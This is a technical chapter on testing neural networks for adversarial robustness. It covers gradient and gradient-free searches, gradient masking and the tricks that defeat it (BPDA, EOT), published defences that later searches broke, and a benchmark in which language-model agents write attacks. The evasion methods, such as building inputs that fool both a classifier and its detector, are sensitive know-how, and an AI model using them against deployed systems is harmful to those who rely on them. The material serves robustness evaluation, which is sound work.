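x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(f(x_t) − y) · sign(∇f(x_t)) )

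The search raises outputs that are too high and lowers outputs that are too low, which can lead it away from the worst case. Suppose that a network predicts x₁² + x₂, that the correct value at (1.5, 1) is 3.35, and that disturbances can shift each input by up to 0.5 without changing the correct value. The prediction is 3.25, slightly too low, so the search lowers both inputs. With α = 0.25 it reaches (1, 0.5) in two steps, where the prediction is 1.5 and the error is 1.85. Raising both inputs would have led to the true worst case at (2, 1.5), where the prediction is 5.5 and the error is 2.15.

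The remedy is to run two searches, one that maximises f(x) − y and one that maximises y − f(x), and to keep the larger error. This also avoids the problem that the formula above gives no direction at inputs where the prediction is exactly right. Random restarts are still necessary, because a deep network can have many separate peaks of error in either search.

When the permitted set is a range of operating conditions, the projection clips each condition to its own limits. The conditions may have different units, such as degrees and metres per second, so it helps to rescale each one to the same range before choosing a step size. If the correct value y changes with the conditions, the search has to follow the gradient of f(x) − y(x), and the tester needs derivatives of both the network and the formula or simulation that supplies y.

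Minimum-distance searches also work here if the score margin is replaced with s(x) = τ − |f(x) − y|, where τ is the largest acceptable error. This function is positive while the error is below τ. In the example with τ = 1, lowering both inputs by 0.239 breaks the tolerance, whereas raising them must reach 0.258 to do so. The shortest way to an unacceptable error is therefore to lower the inputs, although the largest error within 0.5 comes from raising them.

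## Evolutionary search and other methods without gradients

A gradient search needs a derivative that the tester can compute and that predicts what a real change to the input will do. Often no such derivative is available. A vendor's model may return only its outputs. A system may include a thermometer that rounds to whole degrees, so the derivative of its reading is zero almost everywhere, even though a rise from 20.4 to 20.6 degrees changes the reading. The loss surface may be flat, or so jagged that the slope at one point doesn't predict the loss a short step away. If the tester may change only a few inputs, but by a large amount, the search has to choose which ones, and the loss has no derivative with respect to a discrete choice.

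Estimating derivatives by changing one component of the input at a time is slow when there are many components. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues point out in *Square Attack* (2019) that gradient masking also affects searches that use such estimates. A search can instead try whole candidate inputs, compare the results and keep the better ones.

### Differential evolution

Differential evolution, which *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) credits to Storn and Price (1997), keeps a population of candidates. It usually starts with random ones and then gives each candidate, called the parent, a challenger:

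1. Mutation: the search picks three other candidates a, b and c and computes v = a + F(b − c), where F is a scale factor, often between 0.5 and 1.
2. Crossover: the challenger takes each coordinate from v with a fixed probability and otherwise from the parent. At least one coordinate always comes from v.
3. Selection: the search runs the network on the challenger and keeps whichever of the two does more damage.

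With a = (0.2, 0.6), b = (0.9, 0.1), c = (0.3, 0.5) and F = 0.5, the difference b − c is (0.6, −0.4). Multiplying it by F gives (0.3, −0.2), and adding this to a gives v = (0.5, 0.4). If the parent is (0.7, 0.9) and crossover takes only the first coordinate from v, the challenger is (0.5, 0.9). It replaces the parent if the network's error is larger there than at the parent.

The spread of the population sets the step size. While the candidates are far apart, b − c is large and the search takes long steps. As they gather around a damaging region, the differences shrink and the search refines its result. Selection only compares candidates' scores, so the loss need not be smooth. But it must vary, because if every candidate scores exactly the same, differential evolution has no information to guide the search, just as a gradient search has none where the loss is flat.

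*One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) made differential evolution well known in this field by using it to change a single pixel to any colour. Each candidate was a list of five numbers, two for the pixel's position and three for its colour. The search ran 400 candidates for up to 100 generations, with a scale factor (F) of 0.5 and no crossover. It needed only the network's class probabilities.

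In the headline result, changing one pixel could change the classification of 64% to 73% of images on three CIFAR-10 networks. Those images came from a Kaggle version of the test set that includes blurred, rotated and otherwise altered pictures, and the networks misclassified some of them even before the pixel change. On correctly classified images from the original test set, the rates were 23% to 35%.

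Su and colleagues also tried random one-pixel changes on the Kaggle images. These succeeded on 50%, 42% and 16% of images on the three networks, compared with 69%, 73% and 64% for differential evolution. The paper reports the same budget of 80,000 evaluations for both methods but also describes the random search as 100 tries per image, so part of the gap may come from a smaller budget. Another good comparison would have been to try every one-pixel change that sets each colour channel to its minimum or maximum. A 32 × 32 image has only 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 such changes, while differential evolution used 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on average.

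The pixel changes were large, averaging 123 to 145 brightness levels out of 255 in each colour. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), which also rewarded candidates for being inconspicuous, reports an average change of about 19 levels with five altered pixels. Neither figure can serve as a margin in an ordinary norm. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* notes that a network may be vulnerable to small changes spread over the whole image but not to one-pixel changes, or the reverse.

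### A search on nuclear surrogates

The inputs to engineering models are often few and physically meaningful, which suits differential evolution well. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) applies it to networks that predict the flow in a heat exchanger of a kind studied for advanced reactors. Such a network, called a surrogate, takes milliseconds to approximate a simulation that takes 45 to 90 minutes. It has 102 inputs: the coolant's inlet velocity and temperature, and the heat flux at 100 points along the wall. Its 15,908 outputs are the pressure and three velocity components at each of 3,977 points.

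The team trained four architectures on 1,236 simulations. Their average errors on 310 held-out simulations were between 1.3% and 1.5%. The search could then replace up to k inputs, with k equal to 1, 3, 5 or 10. Each new value had to lie within one standard deviation of that input's average in the training data, which for the inlet velocity meant 4.25 to 4.77 metres per second.

A candidate consisted of k pairs, each containing an input and its new value. The population had 40 × k members and evolved for up to 150 generations, so a search took up to 6,000 evaluations at k = 1 and 60,000 at k = 10. Mutation started from the best candidate so far instead of a random one. The search maximised the relative error, which is the length of the difference between the altered and original predictions divided by the length of the original prediction.

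The table gives the share of the 310 test cases in which the search raised this figure above 30%, and the largest value it found.

| Architecture | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 | Largest error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 22.6% | 36.1% | 38.3% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 47.7% | 62.3% | 47.7% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% | 100% | 62.8% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% | 37.0% |

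How often a single altered input is enough depends heavily on the error threshold. At 10%, one input was enough in every case for three of the architectures and in 87% of cases for NOMAD. At 20%, it was enough in 52% to 71% of cases, and at 40% it was never enough. According to the paper's summary, changing fewer than 1% of the inputs produced errors of 37% to 63%. But one input out of 102 is already 0.98%, and S-DeepONet's highest errors required changing at least three.

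Roy and colleagues attribute the differences between architectures to how sensitivity is spread over the inputs. If sᵢ measures how strongly the whole output responds to a small change in input i, their effective dimension is (the sum of the sᵢ)² divided by the sum of the sᵢ². It equals 2 if two inputs matter equally and the others not at all. POD-DeepONet has an effective dimension of 1.02, which means that one input dominates and altering more of them adds little. It also builds each output field from only 32 fixed patterns, which limits how wrong the result can be. S-DeepONet has an effective dimension of 4.4. It reads the heat-flux profile in sequence, and the last few points strongly influence the result. MIMONet and NOMAD spread their sensitivity over about 32 inputs and fail more often as k grows. This explanation fits the results, but with only four networks it has not been tested.

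The 1.5% figure measures the distance from a simulation, while the 37% to 63% figures measure the distance from the network's own original prediction. Comparing them is reasonable if a sensor is faulty, because the true flow has not changed and the original prediction was close to it. But even a perfect surrogate would give a wrong answer if it received a wrong inlet velocity. If the inlet velocity has really changed, the flow changes too, and some of the apparent error is a correct response to that change. Separating this response from real error would require a simulation of the altered conditions.

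The altered heat-flux profiles are also less like the training data than the paper suggests. Every training profile is a multiple of the same half sine wave, and so is any mixture of them. A profile with one point out of line is not such a mixture, so it lies outside the convex hull of the training data, although Roy and colleagues place it inside. At the end of the wall, where the flux falls to zero, the smallest permitted replacement is 6,285 watts per square metre. Such a spike would pass a check on each input's range but fail a check on the profile's shape. This objection does not apply to the single-input results for the other three architectures, because those searches always altered the inlet velocity or temperature. All the successful single-input changes, on all four networks, also passed a standard statistical check on the outputs.

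Random changes exceeded the 30% threshold in at most 8.7% of cases, which the paper takes as proof that differential evolution exploits structure in the networks. But each case got only 50 random tries, while differential evolution could use 18,000 evaluations at k = 3. A smaller comparison with PGD had mixed results. On POD-DeepONet, differential evolution succeeded in 34% of cases and PGD in at most 6%, but on NOMAD with ten altered inputs, PGD succeeded in 82% and differential evolution in 66%. PGD took 100 steps of 0.01. If each step moved an input by that amount, a run could cover only half the permitted range. PGD's success rate on POD-DeepONet also fell from 6% at k = 1 to 0% at k = 3, although every change allowed at k = 1 is also allowed at k = 3.

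Differential evolution missed some failures in the same way. For POD-DeepONet at the 20% threshold, its success rate fell from 73.6% at k = 3 to 71.9% at k = 5. The true rate cannot fall as k increases, so the search at k = 5 must have missed at least five cases.

### Learning the shape of the search

CMA-ES, the covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws each generation of candidates from an explicit Gaussian distribution instead of using the differences between existing candidates. The mean sets the distribution's centre, the step size sets its overall width, and the covariance matrix sets its shape. After evaluating the candidates, CMA-ES moves the mean to a weighted average of the most damaging ones and stretches the distribution along the directions that led to them. The step size grows when successive moves of the mean point the same way and shrinks when they cancel out.

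Suppose the mean is (0, 0) and the three most damaging candidates are (0.9, 0.8), (0.6, 0.7) and (0.3, 0.0). With equal weights, the new mean is (0.6, 0.5). These three candidates lie roughly along a diagonal, so the next cloud is longer in that direction, and more of its candidates change both inputs together. This helps when conditions do damage mainly in combination, such as a high temperature with a high flow rate.

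Like differential evolution, CMA-ES needs only a ranking of the candidates. However, its covariance matrix has n(n + 1)/2 separate entries for n inputs, which is 55 for ten operating conditions but about 4.7 million for a CIFAR-10 image. The full method therefore suits problems with at most a few hundred inputs. It is also designed for quantities that vary continuously. Roy and colleagues preferred differential evolution because their candidates combined new values with a choice of inputs. Rounding an index to the nearest input works best when neighbouring inputs have similar effects, as neighbouring points on a wall do, but the inlet temperature and the first heat-flux point are neighbours only in the numbering.

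### Random search that keeps improvements

A search can also do without a population. It makes a random change to its current candidate, keeps the change if the loss improves and discards it otherwise. The Square Attack, which Andriushchenko and colleagues designed for images, works this way. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε:

1. The search covers the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifting every colour by +ε or −ε at random.
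2. It picks a square at a random position and chooses +ε or −ε for each colour inside it.
3. It runs the network once and keeps the new square only if the score margin falls.
4. It repeats the last two steps with smaller and smaller squares until the network makes a mistake or the budget runs out.

With a budget of 10,000 queries, the area of the square halves after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 steps. If the square starts at 10% of the area of a 32 × 32 image, its sides shrink from 10 pixels to 4 after three halvings. The search finds a rough pattern with large squares, then refines it with small ones.

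Two observations make the Square Attack efficient. Successful ℓ∞ changes usually move almost every pixel value by the full ε, as the linear case predicts, so the search tries only changes of +ε or −ε. Image networks also process small patches of neighbouring pixels together, and a uniform square affects many patches in the same way. On ImageNet, the Square Attack needed on average between a third and just over half as many queries as the best earlier ℓ∞ method of its kind. On some standard benchmarks, it also found more adversarial examples than white-box searches.

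Andriushchenko and colleagues prove that this type of random search approaches a point where the gradient is zero if the loss is smooth and the random changes satisfy certain conditions. Such a point may be far from the worst case, and the square-shaped changes do not directly satisfy one of the conditions. The practical evidence for the method is therefore stronger than the theory.

Sparse-RS extends the idea to changes of at most k pixels. It starts with k random pixels. At each step it swaps some of them for others, gives each new pixel a random extreme colour, and keeps the swap if the loss improves. It swaps fewer pixels per step as the run goes on.

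Some systems return only the predicted label, so most changes to the input don't visibly affect the output. A label-only search typically starts from an input that the network gets wrong and works back towards the original. If the two are 8 units apart, repeatedly halving the line between them locates a boundary point to within 0.008 units in ten queries. The search then tries sideways moves that stay on the wrong side of the boundary but come closer to the original input. Like any minimum-distance search, it gives an upper bound on the robustness margin, but it usually takes many more queries because each label carries little information.

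### Gradient proposals, tested on the true loss

Testers can search for adversarial changes to a few pixels with or without gradients, but neither approach is reliable alone. The standard test is an ensemble of Sparse-RS, a gradient-free method, and two versions of sparse PGD, which uses gradient steps to choose both the pixels and their colours. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) investigates why the ensemble is necessary by measuring how well gradients predict the effect of changing a pixel.

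A full change to one pixel can be too large for the gradient to predict its effect. Suppose that changing a pixel by v changes the score margin by −v + 2v². The slope at zero is −1, so a change of 1 should lower the margin by 1 according to the gradient, but it actually raises the margin by 1. A change of 0.1 lowers the margin by 0.08, close to the predicted 0.1.

Real networks behave in a similar way. The correlation between the effect of altering a new pixel, as predicted from the gradient, and the true effect was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine robust CIFAR-10 networks and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet networks. On two of the robust ImageNet networks, altering the pixels with the most promising gradients made the classification slightly safer on average. Gradients were better at identifying which altered pixels the search could restore. On the four robust ImageNet networks, the rank correlation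 with the true effect was 0.63 to 0.65 for restoring a pixel, compared with 0.06 to 0.12 for altering a new one.

Gradient-guided random search (GRS), a hybrid method built on these measurements, uses gradients only to suggest pixel swaps. It weakly favours new pixels with a high predicted effect, so a pixel whose score is four standard deviations higher is only about 2.7 times as likely to be added. When GRS chooses pixels to remove, the same gap makes a pixel about 55 times as likely to be removed. The sign of the gradient sets the colour of each new pixel. GRS then runs the network on the result and keeps the swap only if the true loss improves. Until a swap succeeds, it avoids pixels it has already tried.

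The table shows robust accuracy for four of the 18 main comparisons. Lower figures mean a stronger search. Each search ran for 10,000 steps. The last column counts an image as robust only if both the ensemble and GRS failed on it.

| Network and number of pixels | Better sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Ensemble | GRS | Ensemble and GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ∞ robustness (Gowal), 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 6.3% | 4.6% | 3.8% |
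| CIFAR-10, trained for ℓ2 robustness (Sehwag), 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 3.9% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse PGD (sTRADES), 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 61.3% | 58.0% | 56.3% |
| ImageNet, robust transformer (XCiT), 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 28.4% | 26.4% | 23.4% |

GRS was stronger than the ensemble or within one percentage point of it in 17 of the 18 comparisons, all except the second row. The last column has the lowest value in every row, so even the strongest single search missed adversarial examples that another search found.

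Checking each swap against the true loss mattered most. When GRS accepted every suggested swap instead, robust accuracy on the Gowal network rose from 4.6% to 26.1%. It is still unclear why GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on the sTRADES network, where the gradients were misleading by every measure in the paper.

### What the queries cost

A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, regardless of the number of inputs. A search without gradients has to discover which inputs matter, and the compute this takes depends on how rare the useful ones are. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* analyses a simple model in which a search may alter 20 of 1,024 pixels, 50 pixels are helpful, and the search needs ten of those to succeed. Swapping pixels at random and keeping every improvement takes about 300 steps on average. If the search changed sets of pixels without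 checking for improvement, at most about one set in 70 million would succeed.

By the same formula, the expected number of steps depends on the number of helpful pixels as well as the size of the image. On an ImageNet image of 50,176 pixels, it rises to about 15,000, roughly in proportion to the image size, if the number of helpful pixels stays at 50. If the share of helpful pixels stays the same instead, it is about 270, slightly fewer than for the small image.

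Another way to reduce the number of queries is to fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to choose the next candidate. *GRAPE* (Suwandi and Yin, 2026) uses such a model to estimate the local gradient. It needed an average of 216 queries to find an adversarial example on MNIST and 341 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1,971 and 3,222 for random search. The networks and perturbation sizes also differed between the two datasets, so the higher numbers for CIFAR-10 cannot be attributed to dimension alone.

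For a network that the tester can differentiate, PGD is usually the faster first test. A run of 100 steps takes about as much compute as 300 forward passes, whereas Roy and colleagues allowed differential evolution thousands of passes. The slower search is still worth running as a check, because it fails for different reasons. A white-box tester has all the information that a black-box search uses and more, so if differential evolution or Sparse-RS finds a larger error in the same permitted set, the gradient search was inadequate. On the sTRADES network, sparse PGD alone would have suggested a robust accuracy of 80.5%, but Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, showed that it was at most 61.4%.

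The tester can also include the results of the gradient search in the first generation of differential evolution. Selection never replaces a candidate with a less damaging one, so differential evolution cannot end with a smaller error than the gradient search found.

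## What a search that finds nothing shows

However many searches a tester runs, some inputs usually survive all of them. A success and a failure support very different conclusions:

| Quantity | The search finds a harmful input | The search finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness margin of an input | At most the size of the change found | No lower bound |
| Robust accuracy at ε | At most the share of test inputs that survived | No lower bound |
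| Worst-case error | At least the error found | No upper bound |

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry in security terms, where an attacker needs only one method that works but a defender has to show that no method can. In this literature, a defence is any training method, network design or input filter intended to make a classifier robust.

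Published figures for robust accuracy usually combine successful and failed searches. Suppose a network classifies 1,000 test images correctly, and a search then makes it misclassify 440 of them. This proves that robust accuracy on these images is at most 56%. The other 560 may also have adversarial examples that the search missed, so the true figure could be anywhere from 0% to 56%.

### From "nothing found" to "robust"

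Testers often reason that a search found nothing within ε, so the robustness margin exceeds ε. When they apply this to a system in use, the argument needs three premises that often go unstated:

1. The search would have found an adversarial example if one existed.
2. The network under test is the one in use, with the same preprocessing and numerical precision.
3. The test inputs represent those that the system will meet.

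Each premise can fail while the other two hold. The first failed for a CIFAR-10 classifier that Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-tested in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Its designers had reported a robust accuracy of 50.0% at ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞. A different search, on the same network and with the same ε, lowered the figure to 0.16%. Nearly every image that had survived the original searches therefore had an adversarial example in the permitted set that those searches had missed.

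A failed search is stronger evidence of robustness if the search usually succeeds when an adversarial example exists. Suppose 50 of 100 inputs have an adversarial example within ε. A search that finds 90% of these misses five, so five of the 55 surviving inputs are vulnerable, or 9%. A search that finds only 10% misses 45, so 45 of the 95 survivors are vulnerable, or 47%, which is only slightly below the 50% that were vulnerable before the search. The tester sees only which inputs survived and cannot tell from that how many vulnerable ones the search missed.

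The second premise failed for a defence that compresses an image to its strongest frequency components, rebuilds it and classifies the result. Its designers claimed over 75% accuracy on MNIST digits with up to 55 altered pixels. They had searched for adversarial examples on the classifier without the compression, then checked whether compression restored the correct classification. Tramèr and colleagues instead ran an existing search on the whole system. It needed to change a median of 14.8 pixels, about the same as the 15 reported for an undefended network.

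Numerical precision can cause a similar mismatch. Yu and colleagues put the maximum truncation error at 2⁻¹⁰ for 16-bit numbers and 2⁻²³ for 32-bit numbers. Near 20, neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 1/64 apart. Suppose that at the worst point in the permitted set, the true class scores 20.003 and the next-highest class scores 20.000. A 32-bit network classifies this point correctly. In a 16-bit copy, both scores round to 20, and the predicted class depends on which one the software lists first. Rounding inside the hidden layers can shift the scores further.

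The third premise can fail even if the search is perfect. In the one-input network from the first section, whose score margin is the smaller of 100x and 10 − x, every input between 4 and 6 has a robustness margin of at least 4. A tester who samples only from that range learns nothing about x = 0.2, where the robustness margin is 0.2. The choice of images also affected the one-pixel search of Su and colleagues, which succeeded far more often on a test set with blurred and rotated pictures than on correctly classified images from the original set.

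### How gradient masking works

Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) write in *AutoAdvExBench* that gradient masking is among the most common reasons for false claims of robustness. Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways a defence's design can make gradients useless to a search.

*Shattered gradients* are missing or wrong. Suppose a system rounds its input x to the nearest 0.1 before classifying it, and the score margin is 0.62 minus the rounded value. At x = 0.52, the rounded value is 0.5 and the score margin is 0.12. A tiny change to x does not change the rounded value, so the derivative is zero and PGD never moves, although raising x to 0.66 causes an error.

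To get round this, the tester runs the system normally on the forward pass but replaces the rounding on the backward pass with a similar function that has a useful slope. The function "output equals input" works here. With this slope, the search raises x in steps of 0.05 to 0.57, 0.62 and then 0.67, where the score margin is −0.08. Athalye and colleagues call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). It works on many filters that clean up an image before classification, because their output resembles their input. Using the substitute on the forward pass as well usually ruins the search, because it then attacks a different system.

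A derivative can also be useless even when it exists. The classifier that fell from 50.0% to 0.16% is a k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest tenth of the values in each layer and sets the rest to zero. Any small change to the input alters which values are kept. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the score margin along a random direction and found that it jumped repeatedly within a 0.1% change to the input. The slope is well defined between jumps, but it doesn't predict the margin beyond the next jump.

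*Stochastic gradients* come from systems that make random choices during classification, such as resizing the image by a random amount. Each gradient describes only the random choice that produced it. If the slope for some pixel is +11 for half of the choices and −9 for the other half, raising the pixel increases the loss on average, but a single gradient gives the wrong sign half the time. The average of 400 gradients gives the wrong sign only about 2% of the time. The standard remedy, expectation over transformation (EOT), averages gradients at every step. For a defence that randomly switches off parts of the network, averaging ten gradients per step was enough.

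*Vanishing and exploding gradients* occur when a system repeats a computation many times, for example to "purify" an image before classifying it. Backpropagation multiplies the slopes of all the repetitions. Over 50 repetitions, a slope of 0.5 each time gives a product of about 10⁻¹⁵, and a slope of 1.5 gives about 600 million. BPDA helps here too, because it lets the tester skip the whole loop on the backward pass. The tester can instead search only among images that the loop leaves unchanged.

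### Defences that later searches broke

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference. All nine claimed robustness against white-box searches, but none came with a certificate (a proof that no adversarial example exists in a given region). Seven relied on one of these three effects, and the new searches broke six of those completely and one partially. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen newer defences from leading conferences and found every one less robust than claimed.

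The table shows some of the largest corrections. The permitted set in every row is an ℓ∞ ball of radius about 8/255. The third network classifies ImageNet photographs, and the others classify CIFAR-10 images.

| Defence | Earlier robust accuracy | After re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros) | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
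| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (purifies the image with a generative model) | 46% | 9% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| Max-Mahalanobis training loss | 24% | under 0.5% |
| Error-correcting codes (many small classifiers vote) | 57% | under 5% |

Most of the designers had tried to break their own work. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defences tested with adaptive searches, meaning searches built for the particular defence, rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The team still broke all thirteen defences. This result does not give a failure rate for defences in general, because the team picked cases to illustrate different strategies. But it fixed its list before it knew the outcomes, and conference reviewers had found every defence on the list convincing.

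The successful searches were usually simpler than the ones they replaced. For the k-winners-take-all network, the designers had run PGD for only 20 to 40 steps. The team ran 100 steps and, at each one, averaged the gradient over 20,000 randomly shifted copies of the image to smooth out the jumps. This takes two million backward passes per image but requires no new technique.

The software for the error-correcting defence passed the scores through a chain of exponentials and logarithms that ruined the gradients numerically. Removing the chain and searching on the score margin brought robust accuracy below 20%. The team then targeted each of the nine wrong classes five times from random starting points and counted any success along the way, which brought robust accuracy below 5%.

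A search can also fail with good gradients if it optimises the wrong objective. One of the thirteen defences was a detector that adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the scores shift too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of adversarial examples at ε = 8/255. PGD pushes the wrong class's score abnormally high, and minimum-distance searches stop so close to the decision boundary that noise moves the image back across it. The detector picks up both effects. Tramèr and colleagues instead searched for a change that gives the image the same scores as an ordinary image of another class, averaging over the noise during the search. Every image they altered this way fooled the classifier and evaded the detector.

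### Searches written by AI agents

Designing a search for each new defence takes expert time, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody could automate it. *AutoAdvExBench* tests this by giving language-model agents a defence's source code, a limit ε and 1,000 images, and asking them to write the search. The task suits automation because success is easy to verify. The benchmark contains 51 defences in their original research code and 24 with short, clean code from a teaching course. An agent succeeds if it reduces a defence's accuracy to less than half its original value.

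The agent that did best on research code, built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 real defences and 13 of the 24 teaching exercises. An agent built on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the exercises but fewer of the real defences (the paper gives both six and nine). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the counts are not an estimate of what agents can do now.

The agents worked in four stages, and some of the best agent's failures came too early to show much about robustness. It ran 31 of the 51 defences in the form a search needs and obtained gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13 and PGD on 11. The search never properly began for the 20 defences that the agent could not run. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an obsolete version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that this version lacks. In one case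 an agent bypassed an awkward component by using the sum of the input pixels as its gradient, which gave the search no useful direction. The agent never found the right repair when gradient masking was the obstacle.

Carlini and colleagues also caution that a successful search does not settle whether a published method works, because they may have used poor settings or a simplified version of it. The success still proves that the network they tested is vulnerable.

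### Reinforcement learning: robustness or masking?

These ideas can be applied to new claims, such as the one in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. During training, the network guesses a class at random according to its own probabilities and learns from a reward for correct guesses, rather than directly from the correct label. To encourage exploration, half of the training guesses don't use these probabilities. The resulting CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 88.5%, compared with 90.7% for the same network after ordinary training.

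Under PGD with 250 steps and an ℓ2 limit, the difference in robust accuracy was enormous:

| ε | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 53.9% | 25.4% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 11.2% | 5.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 75.0% | 71.2% | 70.1% | 69.1% | 65.5% | 60.8% | 55.8% |

Robust accuracy in the second row falls suspiciously slowly. It drops by only two points when the radius ε quadruples from 0.5 to 2. At ε = 7, a change of the maximum allowed size shifts each colour value by about 32 brightness levels out of 255, and the network still seems to classify more than half of the images correctly.

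Zou and colleagues ran PGD on the ordinary network and transferred the altered images to the network trained by reinforcement learning, with the same norm and the same ε of 7. The second network's accuracy on them was 8.3%. These images lie in the permitted set, so its robust accuracy is at most 8.3%. Running PGD directly on that network gave 55.8%, an overestimate of more than 47 points. A second direct run with the same stated settings gave 48.8%, a large difference for a search that has converged.

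Tests in other permitted sets gave similar results. Under PGD with an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the reinforcement-learning network kept 15.8% accuracy and the ordinary one 13.4%. The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced accuracy to 12.0% and 11.6%, respectively.

The apparent robustness is therefore almost entirely masking. Zou and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, that training of this kind hides adversarial examples from a gradient search without removing them. They found that successive PGD gradients in the ordinary network pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. In the other network the similarity was about −0.2, so each step partly undid the one before. That network's gradients were also about six times smaller, but that alone cannot have stopped the search, because PGD under ℓ2 divides the gradient by its length.

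Zou and colleagues see some practical benefit in making an attacker work harder, but this has no benefit for someone measuring a margin. Athalye and colleagues point out that one network is not more robust than another just because finding adversarial examples on it takes ten seconds instead of one.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training, which trains the network on adversarial examples, gave a less clear result. The combined network had 32.4% accuracy under the Square Attack, compared with 19.6% for ordinary adversarial training. Its accuracy was 48.6% under ℓ2 PGD, but only 22.6% to 30.9% on transferred examples, depending on their source. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) interprets high white-box accuracy with only fair black-box accuracy as a mixture of masking and real improvement, which seems the best interpretation here. The size of the real improvement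 is unknown because Zou and colleagues leave searches designed for such networks to future work.

### Checking a search that failed

The same comparisons can serve as routine checks. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs, and Tramèr and colleagues add that too few steps or restarts can hide failures. Each check can expose a bad search, but passing it doesn't prove that the search is good.

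| Check | Warning sign | How a bad search can still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Raise ε until every classifier must fail | Some inputs survive, or success stops growing | It finds distant errors and misses near ones |
| Add steps and restarts | Robust accuracy keeps falling | It is stuck, so more steps change nothing |
| Compare PGD with a single gradient step | The single step succeeds more often | Both follow the same useless gradient |
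| Run a search without gradients, or sample at random | It breaks inputs that the gradient search missed | The second search is too weak or too short |
| Transfer adversarial examples from another network | They do more damage than the direct search | The two networks are too different |

For the first check, a tester can sometimes work out in advance a limit on every classifier's accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the ℓ∞ limit ε is 0.5, a search can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier gives that grey image only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy cannot exceed 10%. The paper that proposed the error-correcting defence reported nearly 40% at this ε. It plotted accuracy against ε and presented the falling curve as evidence that there was no masking, but the curve should have fallen to 10% or less by ε = 0.5.

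A search can overestimate the robustness margin even when its curve reaches zero. In the one-input network at x = 0.2, a search that follows the slope moves right, away from the nearby boundary at x = 0. It succeeds only once ε exceeds 9.8 and it can cross the boundary at x = 10. The search therefore passes the check, but its estimate of the margin is 49 times the true value of 0.2.

Adding steps to that search wouldn't help either. At a smaller ε, it stops at the edge of the permitted set and gives the same answer after ten steps or ten thousand. Where rounding has reduced the gradient to zero, the search never leaves its starting point. A stable result can therefore mean that the search has found the worst case or that it cannot move. Restarts distinguish the two only if some of them start where the gradient is informative.

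Transferred examples gave an early sign of a problem with thermometer encoding. Its designers reported 80% robust accuracy under their own white-box search, but only 67% on adversarial examples made for a different network. The white-box search had full access to the network, so it should have reduced accuracy at least as much. When transferred examples fail, they are much weaker evidence that a network is robust. The designers of the k-winners-take-all network called transfer from an independently trained copy the strongest black-box test, and their network withstood it. Tramèr and colleagues reply that two networks can differ greatly inside even if they share an architecture, and that the best transfer searches typically succeed less than half the time. Such a search therefore usually cannot refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less, including the claim of exactly 50% made for this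 network.

Gradient-free searches do not depend on similarity between networks, but they need many queries. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 samples for a random search. Even then, a random pattern of changes is a weak test in high dimensions, because most of its effects cancel out.

Checking whether a search was adequate is itself a search, so the same asymmetry applies. One warning sign proves that the estimate of robustness is wrong or at least unfinished, but finding none proves nothing. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) observed that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test for defences that inject random noise. They argue that the signs do not cover every case of masking and cannot be conclusive. Athalye and colleagues had included a similar warning with the original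 list.

### Networks trained against a search

Masking can also arise unintentionally. Adversarial training runs a search on each batch of training images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the images the search returns. The loss can fall because the network becomes correct throughout the permitted set, or because that particular search no longer finds the network's errors. Neither the training loss nor repeating the same search after training can distinguish the two cases.

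Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training made a network less robust. The encoding's designers trained the network against a seven-step search they had built for the encoded inputs. The network learned to withstand that search, keeping 80% accuracy, but BPDA reduced its accuracy to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding gave about 50% at the same ε. The k-winners-take-all network had the same problem, but more severely. Tramèr and colleagues found that many defences combined with adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone, because the search used in training was too weak.

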